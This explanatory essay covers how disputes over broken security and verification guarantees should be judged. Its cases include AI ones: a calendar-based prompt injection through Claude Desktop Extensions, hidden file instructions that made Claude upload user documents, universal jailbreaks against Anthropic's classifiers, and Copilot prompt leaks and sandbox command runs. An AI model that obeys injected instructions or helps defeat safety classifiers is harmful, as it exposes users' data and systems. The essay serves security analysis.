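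Even then, the claim may stand. If the company promised only that its results hold in exact arithmetic, the verdict on Order2 is "claim stands, gap found". Some developers have promised more. According to Szász and colleagues, the verifier DeepPoly is claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic. The Precision network refutes that claim if it covers the deployed network's rounding at any precision, but not if it covers only the verifier's own rounding.

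### Faults in the certifier's own code

A deployed certifier is a program, and it may differ from the method its designers proved correct on paper. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. That certifier relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the picture changes. If the top class leads every other class by more than the relevant constant times ε, no change of length ε can alter the predicted class.

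The worst fault was in the code that computes these constants. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST model and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This hardly affected the true constants, but the code then returned values that were far too small. The certifier rated 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits as correctly classified and robust to L2 changes of up to 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified digits, Tobler and colleagues found a change within that distance that changed the model's classification.

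The second fault made the certifier approve any output in which all the class scores are equal, whatever the radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for a picture that produces such an output. The third fault was that rounding could make the computed constant 0 in models with extremely small weights. A constant of 0 would mean that no change to the picture affects the scores.

Any of these faults refutes a claim that the certifier issues only true certificates. The first and third require an attacker who can influence the weights, but the second needs only a chosen image. Ordinary programming errors did far more damage here than Jia and Rinard's careful search for inputs where the top class leads only narrowly, so someone looking for faults with limited time should probably read the certifier's code before studying its rounding.

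Tobler and colleagues also found an unsafe step in the method itself, which approaches a key quantity from below and can underestimate it. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, using exact fractions and a method that approaches the quantity from above. On one MNIST model, it certified 95.74% of test digits at a radius of 0.3, nearly the same as the unverified certifier's 95.76%. Their theorem still applies to a network computed with exact numbers, and they acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

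### How VNN-COMP judges borderline counterexamples

The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, have to settle many disputes over rounding. For each problem, a tool must either prove a property or produce a counterexample. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation, and its counterexample has to work when the organisers run it.

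This rule became hard to apply in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by at most a millionth. In the main track, the tolerance raised the number of results counted as incorrect from 62 to 495, because the extra counterexamples contradicted results that tools had reported as proofs. One tool, SobolBox, accounted for 382 of the 433 additional errors. Two other tools swapped fifth and sixth place between the two scorings.

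Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that allowing a tolerance can change the problem. A property may hold within the stated limits but fail when they are relaxed slightly, so a tool with a proof and a tool with a counterexample could both be right. Under the competition's new rules for 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organisers check it by running the network on a CPU with named software versions.

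- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but the result cannot count against any other tool.

The second rule rewards a finder for a borderline case without declaring someone else's proof wrong, which a bounty could well copy.

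The reference computer also rounds, so a tool could in principle prove a true statement about the exact network and still lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues concede that their rules make rulings reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network. This matters less for a bounty, because customers run a product on real machines and the claimant can say which ones the guarantee covers. The bounty's rules should name the processor as well as the software, since the CPU in VNN-COMP depends on the type of machine each team chose.

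### KRACK and the missing step in the Wi-Fi proof

A proof can also leave out a step that the real system performs. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that then protected all modern encrypted Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. When the device receives the third message, it installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. The encryption is safe only if the device never uses the same number twice with one key.

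Wireless messages often get lost, so an access point that receives no reply sends the third message again. An attacker within range can force this by blocking the reply. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet numbers, so it encrypts new packets exactly as it encrypted old ones. An attacker who knows the contents of one packet can work out the contents of another encrypted the same way. Background noise can trigger the same reset with no attacker present.

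A proof published in 2005 established that this four-message exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. KRACK does not reveal the key or impersonate anyone during the exchange, so its discoverers said it contradicts none of the proved properties. The proof did not model when a device installs the key.

Galois, a company that verifies software, supports this reading in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* and adds that the proof's limits were intentional. But it also criticises researchers who sum up their work with statements such as "we have proved this protocol secure". Readers who think a proof covers even slightly more than it does will not look for bugs in the part it leaves out.

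The verdict on the proof is "claim stands, gap found". The gap matters because people want a secret key to keep their traffic private. The attack would have refuted an advertisement promising that WPA2 kept traffic private. A manufacturer could not have avoided the problem by following the standard, because the weakness was in the standard.

*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* uses an automated prover to examine whether attacks of this kind break a required property or show that the required properties were insufficient. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK and gave the first formal argument that the repaired protocol meets its security claims. This work came three years after the attack, partly because the specification runs to more than 3,000 pages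 and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways.

### Vehicles outside their operating conditions

Makers of self-driving vehicles declare an operational design domain, the conditions under which a vehicle is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. The domain is an assumption of the safety guarantee, so a crash in fog that the domain excludes would not contradict a claim of safety within it.

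Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that without a human driver, the definition of safety should include enforcing the limits of the vehicle's operating domain. Engineers could traditionally leave this to a person, such as a pilot who is supposed to avoid extreme weather. In a driverless vehicle, somebody or something else has to do it, and by default that is the vehicle. It should refuse to start a trip outside its domain, and it needs an acceptably safe response if a sudden change forces it out.

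UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves much of this to the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to Koopman and Widen, whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety, but is meant to address the lack of a human operator who could respond to faults. UL's description of the standard's scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and physical attacks such as sensor damage, and calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". So a manufacturer can't ignore such conditions simply because it didn't design the vehicle for them.

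Enforcing the limits depends on the vehicle reliably detecting when it has crossed them. Salvi's *Operational Design Domain* describes a vehicle that continuously compares its surroundings with the declared conditions. If it leaves them, it follows a planned fallback, such as driving to a nearby parking place and waiting for instructions. Even when a vehicle detects the change, new conditions can briefly leave it unable to stop in time if the vehicle in front brakes hard, as Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* describes. The researchers calculate thresholds for deciding whether the vehicle can keep driving or has to make an emergency manoeuvre.

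Stopping is not always safe either. Koopman and Widen describe how a robotaxi that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can hold up emergency vehicles. They also discuss a driving-assistance system linked to at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall concerned a pattern of crashes linked to the system's failure to enforce its operating conditions and ensure that drivers paid attention, rather than one reproducible defect. Declaring those operating conditions had not relieved the manufacturer of responsibility for what happened outside them.

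For an adjudicator, whether a vehicle left its operational design domain (ODD) is a separate question from whether anyone was at fault. A proposal for international guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would avoid assigning blame by replacing "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". If a manufacturer promised safety only within the ODD, a crash outside it leads to the verdict "claim stands, gap found". If the manufacturer also promised that the vehicle would detect that it had left the ODD and stop safely, the same crash can refute the claim.

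### Control, foresight and detection

Rounding, key installation and fog all raise the question of how much a claimant may assume. The claim stands if the claimant published the assumption in advance. Three questions help decide whether there is a gap between the proved system and the deployed one.

Whether a failure counts against a guarantee depends partly on whether the claimant controlled the condition that changed. A company that ships a certified network together with the software that runs it can fix the order of addition and prove its guarantee for that order, so it should not assume exact arithmetic and leave customers with the risk. The libcrux developers should not leave users with the risk either, because they wrote the fast Intel code that could accept an invalid signature.

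Whether a claimant could have foreseen a failure should depend on what was public when they stated the guarantee, because almost any failure looks predictable afterwards. Rounding attacks have been public since 2020, so a claimant today has no excuse for leaving them out. KRACK is harder to judge because the standard allowed an access point to repeat the third message, but the danger went unnoticed for years. A claimant who can foresee a kind of failure but not the particular bug, as with the overflow in Lean's runtime, can at least list the component as trusted.

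A warning about the limits of a proof is useful only to someone who can tell when it applies. A customer can check whether a network runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but few could find out the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and a passenger cannot judge whether fog has become too thick for a car's sensors. When users cannot tell, the claimant should build in a check, for example by preventing the software from running in an environment that the proof does not cover.

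The verdict should be "claim stands, no gap" if the condition was outside the claimant's control, the claimant gave a clear warning, and the user could have noticed the change. If the claimant controlled the condition, or the user could not have noticed the change, any harm that people relied on the guarantee to rule out counts as a gap. An unforeseeable condition can also reveal a gap, but that doesn't show that the claimant was careless. The table applies only if the claimant published each condition as an assumption.

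| Changed condition | Claimant's control | Foreseeable | Detectable by the user | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update to the claimant's own software changes the order of addition | Yes | Yes | No | Claim stands, gap found |
| A customer switches to 32-bit arithmetic despite a clear warning | No | Yes | Yes | Claim stands, no gap |
| A Wi-Fi device installs the same key twice | No | Arguably | No | Claim stands, gap found |
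| A driverless car enters fog that its domain excludes | Partly, through its sensors and fallback | Yes | Not reliably | Claim stands, gap found |

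## Ruling on a disputed break

The three verdicts are easy to apply once both sides agree on the facts and on the text of the claim. In real disputes, the two sides often agree on neither, and the person who rules usually works for one side. Anyone who runs a bounty should therefore publish a procedure for settling disputes before the first submission arrives. The procedure could have six steps.

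1. Before the bounty opens, the claimant names an adjudicator who works for neither side, and someone else to hear appeals.
2. The finder submits the case, the exact version of the system, and everything a stranger needs to repeat the result. The adjudicator has someone independent repeat it.
3. The finder has to show that the case violates the stated property. If the claimant replies that the case also violates an assumption, the claimant has to prove that, and has to show that the assumption was public when the finder began. If the claim stands, the finder has to show that people relied on the guarantee to exclude the harm.
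4. If the technical text of the claim is ambiguous, the adjudicator reads it against the claimant, who wrote it.
5. The adjudicator publishes the wording of the claim, the verdict and the reasons, including which part of the guarantee gave way, and holds back only details that would help an attacker.
6. By a fixed date, the claimant amends the claim or states publicly that it will stay as it is.

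In the third step, each side must prove what it is best placed to know. The finder has the failing case, and the claimant has dated records of what it assumed. Reliance is harder to prove, but a finder can usually point to the claimant's advertising or the reason people buy the product. The adjudicator can accept this evidence on the balance of probabilities, because a ruling of "claim stands, gap found" doesn't imply that the claimant made a false statement.

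The second step requires repeating the result, but an AI system may answer the same question differently each time. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single attempt to repeat it will probably fail, but ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. The rules should state in advance how many attempts the adjudicator will make.

### Anthropic's jailbreak contest

In February 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a public contest in which it had to make several difficult rulings at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the defence under attack, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. One set of classifiers screens what users send to Claude and another screens its replies. No proof backs this defence, but Anthropic was testing a definite property, whether the system resists universal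 jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work for every question on a list.

The contest ran from 3 to 10 February and had eight levels, each with one forbidden question about chemical weapons. Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged throughout. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entries did in the last two.

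Anthropic ruled that one of the four entries, by the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, was a universal jailbreak. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's entry borderline, partly because the jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions. Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic ruled that their entries didn't meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak.

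It is unclear whether the winning entry refuted anything. On the day the contest opened, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak, but that the few that got through would take far more effort to find. One success after five days of failures is consistent with that. A claim that allows any number of exceptions can hardly be refuted, so a bounty needs a more specific one, such as that no participant will get detailed answers to all eight questions with a single strategy. Ismailov and Asanova's entry would refute that claim. Tagliabue's and Aldana's entries would not, but they would reveal a gap in it, because the public wants such questions to stay unanswered however many strategies an attacker uses.

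An adjudicator would have had to decide whether Senft-Grupp's "borderline" entry was universal, which depends on the definition. Anthropic's post refers to "prompting strategies", which could include one that a participant adapts to each question. HackerOne, the bounty platform that helped to run the contest, gave a narrower definition a month later. In its *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a universal jailbreak works "with a single input consistently", which would rule out an entry that needed substantial changes. HackerOne published this definition after the contest, so it should not affect the ruling. If the contest's own guidelines left the point open, the adjudicator should resolve the ambiguity against Anthropic and count the entry as universal.

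The two accounts of the prizes don't quite match either. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne says the smaller prize was for passing the levels "with different jailbreaks". If the first person to finish had used a universal jailbreak, they would have been owed $30,000 under Anthropic's wording but $20,000 under HackerOne's. This didn't come up, because Tagliabue, who finished first, didn't use a universal jailbreak.

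Anthropic paid everyone who had passed all eight levels, $55,000 in total. Tagliabue received $10,000, and Ismailov and Asanova received $20,000. The other two winners received $25,000 between them, although neither had qualified for an announced prize. Anthropic could pay them without changing its rulings, and doing so presumably prevented a quarrel over the borderline entry. But participants could not have counted on this money when deciding how much time to spend.

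Anthropic also pointed out that the contest was easier for attackers than real life, because participants could immediately check whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not fix the classifiers in response to attacks. Both points are fair and affect how much a reader should worry, but a claimant who chose the conditions of a contest can't use them afterwards to overturn a ruling.

### Willison's objection

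Anthropic had tested an earlier prototype in private. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. A jailbreak counted as a success only if it produced detailed answers to all ten, and nobody found one that did.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in his blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* that this goal disappointed him. He would have thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions still demonstrated "concerning gaps" in the protection.

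Anthropic's choice has some merit, because someone who wants to build a chemical weapon probably needs answers to many questions, and a method that works on all of them is much more useful than one that has to be reinvented each time. Still, even one answer can be dangerous, and Anthropic's later figures show that partial successes were common. In an automated test of the improved system, 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. In the public contest, 339 people passed the first level. If Anthropic had claimed that its classifiers block every forbidden question, any one of those 339 results would have disproved the claim.

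Willison published his objection on the day the public contest opened, before Anthropic had announced any prizes. Two days later, Anthropic added a $10,000 prize that did not require a universal jailbreak, which partly addressed his objection. It still required answers to all eight questions, so a participant who got seven could not claim a prize.

### Errors by an automated grader

The participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system, far too many for people to judge, so Anthropic used Claude as the grader. Claude compared each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards, and passed the answer if the two shared enough detail.

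The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. In most of these cases, participants resubmitted. Anthropic fixed the errors during its analysis and regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

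Those were the right submissions to check. A wrong refusal on the first question wastes a few minutes of a participant's time, but one on the last question can cost $20,000. A bounty's human reviewers should therefore focus on results that could change a verdict or a prize.

The grader had a more basic weakness that a rerun would not reveal. It measured agreement with another model's answer, not accuracy, so an answer could pass by repeating that model's mistakes, and a correct answer could fail because it differed. This is a gap in the grader's specification. Anyone who uses such a grader should either state in the rules that agreement with the reference answer is the test, or have an expert read every entry that would win.

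### LayerX and Claude Desktop Extensions

Participants in the contest at least knew what Anthropic was asking them to do, but someone who reports a flaw outside a contest may not learn how the claimant defines its threat model until the claimant rejects the report.

Claude Desktop Extensions are add-ons that let Claude use programs and services from a user's computer. They are built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, and they run with the user's full privileges and no sandbox. In February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX reported in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that an attacker could use a calendar entry to take over a computer running these extensions. LayerX said its researchers put instructions in a Google Calendar event, then asked Claude to check the latest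 events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to another extension, which ran the attacker's code. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions.

LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, but Anthropic declined to fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports the company's explanation that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because the extensions are tools for a user's own computer, and users choose which ones to install and what permissions to grant. A spokesperson added that the attack requires someone to have intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without asking for permission. Anthropic recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

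Hardly anyone disputed what LayerX had observed. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that even Anthropic did not, and that the debate was about whether AI companies or their customers are responsible for secure settings.

The score is open to question. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, assigned it himself using CVSS, a public scoring system. CVSS reserves 10.0 for attacks that need no action by the victim, but here the victim has to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. Paz could reply that this is an everyday request and not a mistake. In any case, a severity score measures how easy and how damaging an attack is, not whether the attack contradicts a claim, and an adjudicator should not let either party set the score.

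Anthropic's comparison with third-party software is also weaker than it sounds. People who install a program trust its author, but they do not agree to run code from anyone who can put an event in their calendar. Anthropic controls how Claude combines tools, and a user who asks about appointments is unlikely to notice that the request has led to a download. Anthropic's claim stands unless it had promised that outside text could not trigger code, but LayerX still found a gap.

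The strongest point in Anthropic's favor is that these users had turned off the permission prompts. But its own figures suggest that the prompts would have given limited protection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more they saw. A claimant who knows this shouldn't rely much on users reading what they approve.

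The same article shows that Anthropic had not changed its position on local extensions. Anthropic treats the MCP servers behind them like any other software users install, and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. It even moved these servers out of the virtual machine that isolates another product, Claude Cowork, partly because they were hard to audit there and some could not work inside it. But Anthropic also warns in the article that a trusted tool can return malicious text and that ordinary software audits miss this, which is close to what LayerX had reported. Anthropic has since documented settings that let an administrator allow a tool, block it or require approval before it runs. It does not present them as a response to LayerX, and they are of little use to a home user with no administrator.

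Anthropic has accepted other reports about similar products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* covers flaws that Koi Security found in three Claude extensions in 2025. Careless handling of input caused these flaws, and Anthropic fixed them. Anthropic also fixed three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. It therefore seems to accept responsibility for coding errors and for anything that happens before a user consents, but not for what follows from permissions the user has granted. This rule is clear enough to publish, and publishing it would let finders see in advance which reports Anthropic would reject.

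### Russell and Microsoft

A month before LayerX's report, Microsoft had a similar dispute over its AI assistant, Copilot. According to the security firm TecnetOne, the security engineer John Russell published four findings that he considered vulnerabilities. The blog HackingPassion lists among them a leak of Copilot's hidden instructions, a way around its file upload restrictions, and a way to run commands inside its sandbox. Microsoft closed the reports, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

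Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) reports that Microsoft thanked the finder and said the reports were out of scope under its published criteria. Possible reasons included that an attack crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own session, or reveals only information that needs little protection.

These are sensible criteria, but Microsoft listed them together without matching them to the four reports, which could well deserve different verdicts. A sandbox exists to contain commands, so running one inside it harms nobody unless the command escapes. Leaked instructions are harmless unless someone relied on their secrecy. If the restriction on uploads was meant to keep out dangerous files, a way around it is a gap even if Russell harmed no other user. A ruling should therefore give a reason for each report.

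Russell also tried the same methods on Claude, which refused them all. This suggests that Microsoft could have prevented the behaviour and undermines any argument that such behaviour is unavoidable in a language model, but it doesn't show that the behaviour hurt anyone.

Microsoft did act that month when user data was at stake. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack that could send a victim's data to an attacker after one click on a link. Microsoft addressed the flaw, which did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The two decisions fit Microsoft's stated criteria, since the second attack took another person's data. They are better evidence of a consistent rule than Microsoft's general statement, although Microsoft promises only a case-by-case review in its bounty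 terms.

### When the claimant is also the judge

Anthropic and Microsoft each ruled on attacks against their own products. A company saves money and embarrassment by rejecting such a report, yet Anthropic ruled that one contest entry had achieved exactly what its classifiers were meant to prevent. A company can rule fairly on its own product, but outsiders cannot tell a fair rejection from a self-serving one, so people who report attacks distrust both.

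Letting the finder decide would only reverse the bias, because finders have interests too. LayerX, for example, sells security products, and it set the score that made its own discovery sound as serious as possible.

It also makes sense to let the claimant look first, because its engineers know the system best and can start on a repair the same day. A reasonable compromise is to give the claimant a short deadline for a written ruling and let the finder appeal to someone outside. An outside appeal can work even when the evidence is too dangerous to publish, as winning answers about chemical weapons would be for Anthropic. Anthropic had already let outside organisations, including the UK AI Safety Institute, test versions of the prototype. A similar organisation could read disputed entries in confidence and publish only its verdict and reasons.

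### Judges and appeals in smart-contract audits

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that often control large sums of money. Before launching one, developers may sponsor an audit contest, in which many finders search the code for bugs and share a prize pool. Two platforms for such contests, Code4rena and Sherlock, have had to settle thousands of disagreements between sponsors and finders.

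Sponsors should not have the last word on severity, because they can gain a lot of money from a downgrade. Under the standard terms described by Zellic, a security company that offers Code4rena contests, the sponsor gets back 96% of the pool if nobody finds a bug of high or medium severity. With a $100,000 pool, downgrading the only such bug below medium would save the sponsor $96,000.

Code4rena's *Judges* explains that the platform picks an impartial judge for each audit, who considers the sponsor's views but reaches an independent conclusion. Sherlock's older rules left even less room for influence because, according to its *Lead Judge Selection Process*, the highest-ranked judge who signed up became lead judge.

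Sherlock's *Judging* sets out a procedure that can finish without input from the sponsor. A group of judges first sorts the reports and removes duplicates, which takes about five days for 500 reports. A lead judge then rules on the controversial ones and must explain every ruling in writing. Finders have 24 hours to contest the results, after which the lead judge reviews the disputed reports again. A supervising judge employed by the platform can overturn a decision only if it is clearly wrong.

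Platforms differ mainly in who may appeal and who hears the appeal. The table also includes Cantina, which is another audit platform, and Code4rena's bounties, which use a separate procedure.

| Platform | Who may appeal | Who rules on the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | Finders, within 24 hours | The same lead judge, under a supervising judge |
| Code4rena contests | The sponsor and certified finders who submitted a finding, within 48 hours | The same judge |
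| Code4rena bounties | The finder, after the sponsor's written ruling | Judges chosen by Code4rena's staff |
| Cantina | The finder who submitted the report | Cantina |

The 48-hour review comes from Code4rena's *Post-judging QA (PJQA)*, whose rules changed in January 2026 to admit more finders. Sending a case back to the same judge is quick and catches oversights, but it does little to correct bias. For its bounties, Code4rena uses the compromise suggested above. The sponsor has seven days to give a written ruling, and a finder who disagrees can appeal to judges the sponsor did not choose. Claimants who want to rule on breaks of their own guarantees could adopt this procedure almost unchanged.

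In 2023 a group of judges at Code4rena proposed a stricter appeal process. A panel of three, without the original judge, would hear the case, and two of them would have to agree to overturn the original decision. If all three agreed, the decision would count as a clear mistake by the original judge. The appeal would cost $500 up front.

Fees discourage hopeless appeals, but they can also deter good ones. Cantina deducts $100 from a finder's future earnings for an invalid appeal. If a successful appeal is worth $1,000, appealing pays off on average when the finder has more than a 9% chance of winning. With a $500 fee refunded if the appeal succeeds, the chance has to exceed 33%. Sherlock charges reputation points instead of money, which is easier on finders with little cash but harder on newcomers with little reputation.

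Judges can also bear some of the cost of mistakes. Under Sherlock's *The Lead Judge's Role*, an older set of terms, the lead judge lost pay when appeals succeeded. This encourages careful rulings, but it also gives judges a reason to reject appeals against their own rulings, so the penalty works better if someone else decides the appeal.

Code4rena lets finders argue that an issue outside the scope should count, and gives the judge absolute discretion to agree. That is fair to finders in an audit, whose purpose is to find bugs, but it suits a bounty on a formal guarantee poorly, because the judge could treat the claim as broader than it was and declare a true theorem false. The judge can instead recognise the finder's work by ruling "claim stands, gap found", without changing the claim's wording.

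Audit contests such as Code4rena and Sherlock can also find independent judges more easily, because many people can read smart contracts. Few people can tell whether a proof in Lean or F* establishes what its author advertised, and many of them know each other. A bounty on a formal guarantee may have to accept an adjudicator with some connection to the claimant, as long as both sides know about it beforehand.

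### Amending the claim

After a ruling, a claimant can publish the exclusion, widen the guarantee and prove it again, narrow it, or withdraw it.

The easiest response to a gap is to publish the exclusion, as the Model Context Protocol project does in its *Security Policy*. When an AI application starts an MCP server on the same computer, the software that connects them does not protect either program from the other. The policy explains that a malicious server can already run any code because the user has run it. Reports that one of the two programs can crash the other are therefore out of scope, unless an attacker can reach the same faulty code over a network or the attack escapes a sandbox. The project also keeps a longer list of intended behaviours that it does not treat as vulnerabilities.

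An exclusion should cover only the attacks its reason applies to. For example, this exclusion would not settle LayerX's case, because both programs there were honest and the harmful instructions came from a calendar. Like any other assumption, a new exclusion applies only to finders who start work after it is published.

Widening the guarantee takes more work than describing the gap, but it removes the gap. Researchers did this for Wi-Fi by building a model of WPA2 that included key installation, the step missing from the proof that KRACK bypassed. Anthropic made a comparable change to Claude Cowork's defences, though without a proof. Cowork could send data only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account at that address. The filter allowed the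 upload, as designed, because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks whose credentials accompany each request, so the protection covers the account as well as the address.

The adjudicator should rerun the original attack before accepting such a repair. In a later report, LayerX described a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension that Anthropic acknowledged and promised to fix. According to LayerX, the fix was partial and the attack still worked.

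Narrowing a claim is appropriate when only one separable part of it is false. The specification of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, stated that HAWK met a group of extra security requirements, known as BUFF, without any additional protection. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Quang Dao, 2026) refuted this for HAWK "exactly as specified". Some of the requirements have to hold even if the attacker chooses the public key, but HAWK's verification program barely checked whether a key was valid. The verdict on the BUFF claim is "claim refuted", but HAWK's designers could have deleted that claim, or added the missing protection, without giving up their main claim that nobody can forge a signature.

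The HAWK team could not defend its main claim so easily. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of NIST's search for new signature standards (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). On 28 July 2026 a researcher posted an attack, found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, that recovers HAWK's secret keys. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that another cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours and that the HAWK team withdrew its candidate after about 17. Anthropic thanked the team in its announcement for helping to verify the result, so the review had taken longer than those 17 hours.

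According to The Hacker News (2026), the team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover an equivalent secret key. Block size is the main measure of difficulty in attacks of this kind, and the number of steps grows exponentially with it. A key that should have taken about 2¹²⁸ steps to recover would therefore take something like 2⁶⁴. The verdict is "claim refuted", because a signature scheme has to prevent secret key recovery and the attack needed no capability that HAWK's threat model excluded.

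Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, does not consider the scheme completely broken. Leiden University (2026) reports his view that the attack showed this design was less secure than hoped, not that the underlying mathematics had failed. The designers could in principle have claimed a lower level of security or proposed larger keys. But candidates for a standard compete on size and speed as well as security, and a new version would have needed fresh review in the middle of the third round. Ducas's distinction still belongs in the published ruling, because users of other schemes based on related mathematics need to know whether the attack affects them.

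The HAWK team could withdraw overnight partly because HAWK was still a candidate for standardization. Replacing a product that customers depend on may take years, but the claimant can withdraw the claim the same day and tell customers what the product no longer guarantees.

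## How widely to draw the scope of a bounty

The scope of a bounty is the set of systems, attacks and harms for which the claimant will pay. Under a narrow scope, a finder can win only with a counterexample to the stated guarantee, while a broad scope also lets a finder win by causing the harm in a way the guarantee doesn't cover. Whoever drafts the rules chooses the scope before any dispute arises, and that choice largely determines how much discretion an adjudicator has.

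### The case for narrow rules

Narrow rules make results comparable, as research on distillation shows. In distillation, someone trains a cheap "student" model on the answers of an expensive "teacher" model, often against the wishes of the teacher's owner. One defence, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's choice of words so that students learn less from its answers. Its designers reported that students lost about 40% of their accuracy while the teacher lost 20%. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that the student's loss can shrink to a few percent if the attacker may ask the teacher more questions. To compare this defence with a rival, the rules must therefore fix the number of questions.

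Precise rules also let an attacker prove a claim false. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 published defences for image classifiers that later researchers showed to be weaker than their designers had reported. They see this cycle of claims and refutations as a sign of trouble, partly because measuring robustness exactly within an Lp ball is computationally intractable in general. For a bounty, it is closer to a success, because the attackers could refute the claims once the designers had committed to a norm and a radius. Gilmer and colleagues also credit measurable rules with making follow-up research easier.

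A judge needs little discretion when the rules are narrow. A computer can calculate the L2 distance between two pictures, and both sides will get the same number. But a panel of people has to decide whether two pictures show the same object, and they may disagree.

Narrow rules are also fairer to the company making the guarantee. A company that has proved one modest property and described it honestly should not have to pay as if it had promised everything. It also can't budget sensibly for harms that nobody has listed.

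### The case for broad rules

A bounty's scope doesn't limit real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defending image classifiers and found that nearly all assumed the same attacker, who receives a random picture and may change it only within a small Lp ball. They then looked for real systems whose attackers face such limits. They grouped attackers into five categories, from the most restricted to the least.

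| What the attacker may submit | A realistic example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A banned visitor's disguise, which must also get past the guards |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
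| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The empty first row is the most important. An attacker may prefer a change that nobody notices, but Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which the attacker needed one. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with an odd frame around it.

A common example in the papers Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was a stop sign with tiny alterations that would make a self-driving car miss it. They reply that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs already fall over in high winds. This is a strong objection to a claim about the whole car, but a weaker one to a claim about the classifier, because the classifier makes no mistake when it fails to report a sign that is lying face down.

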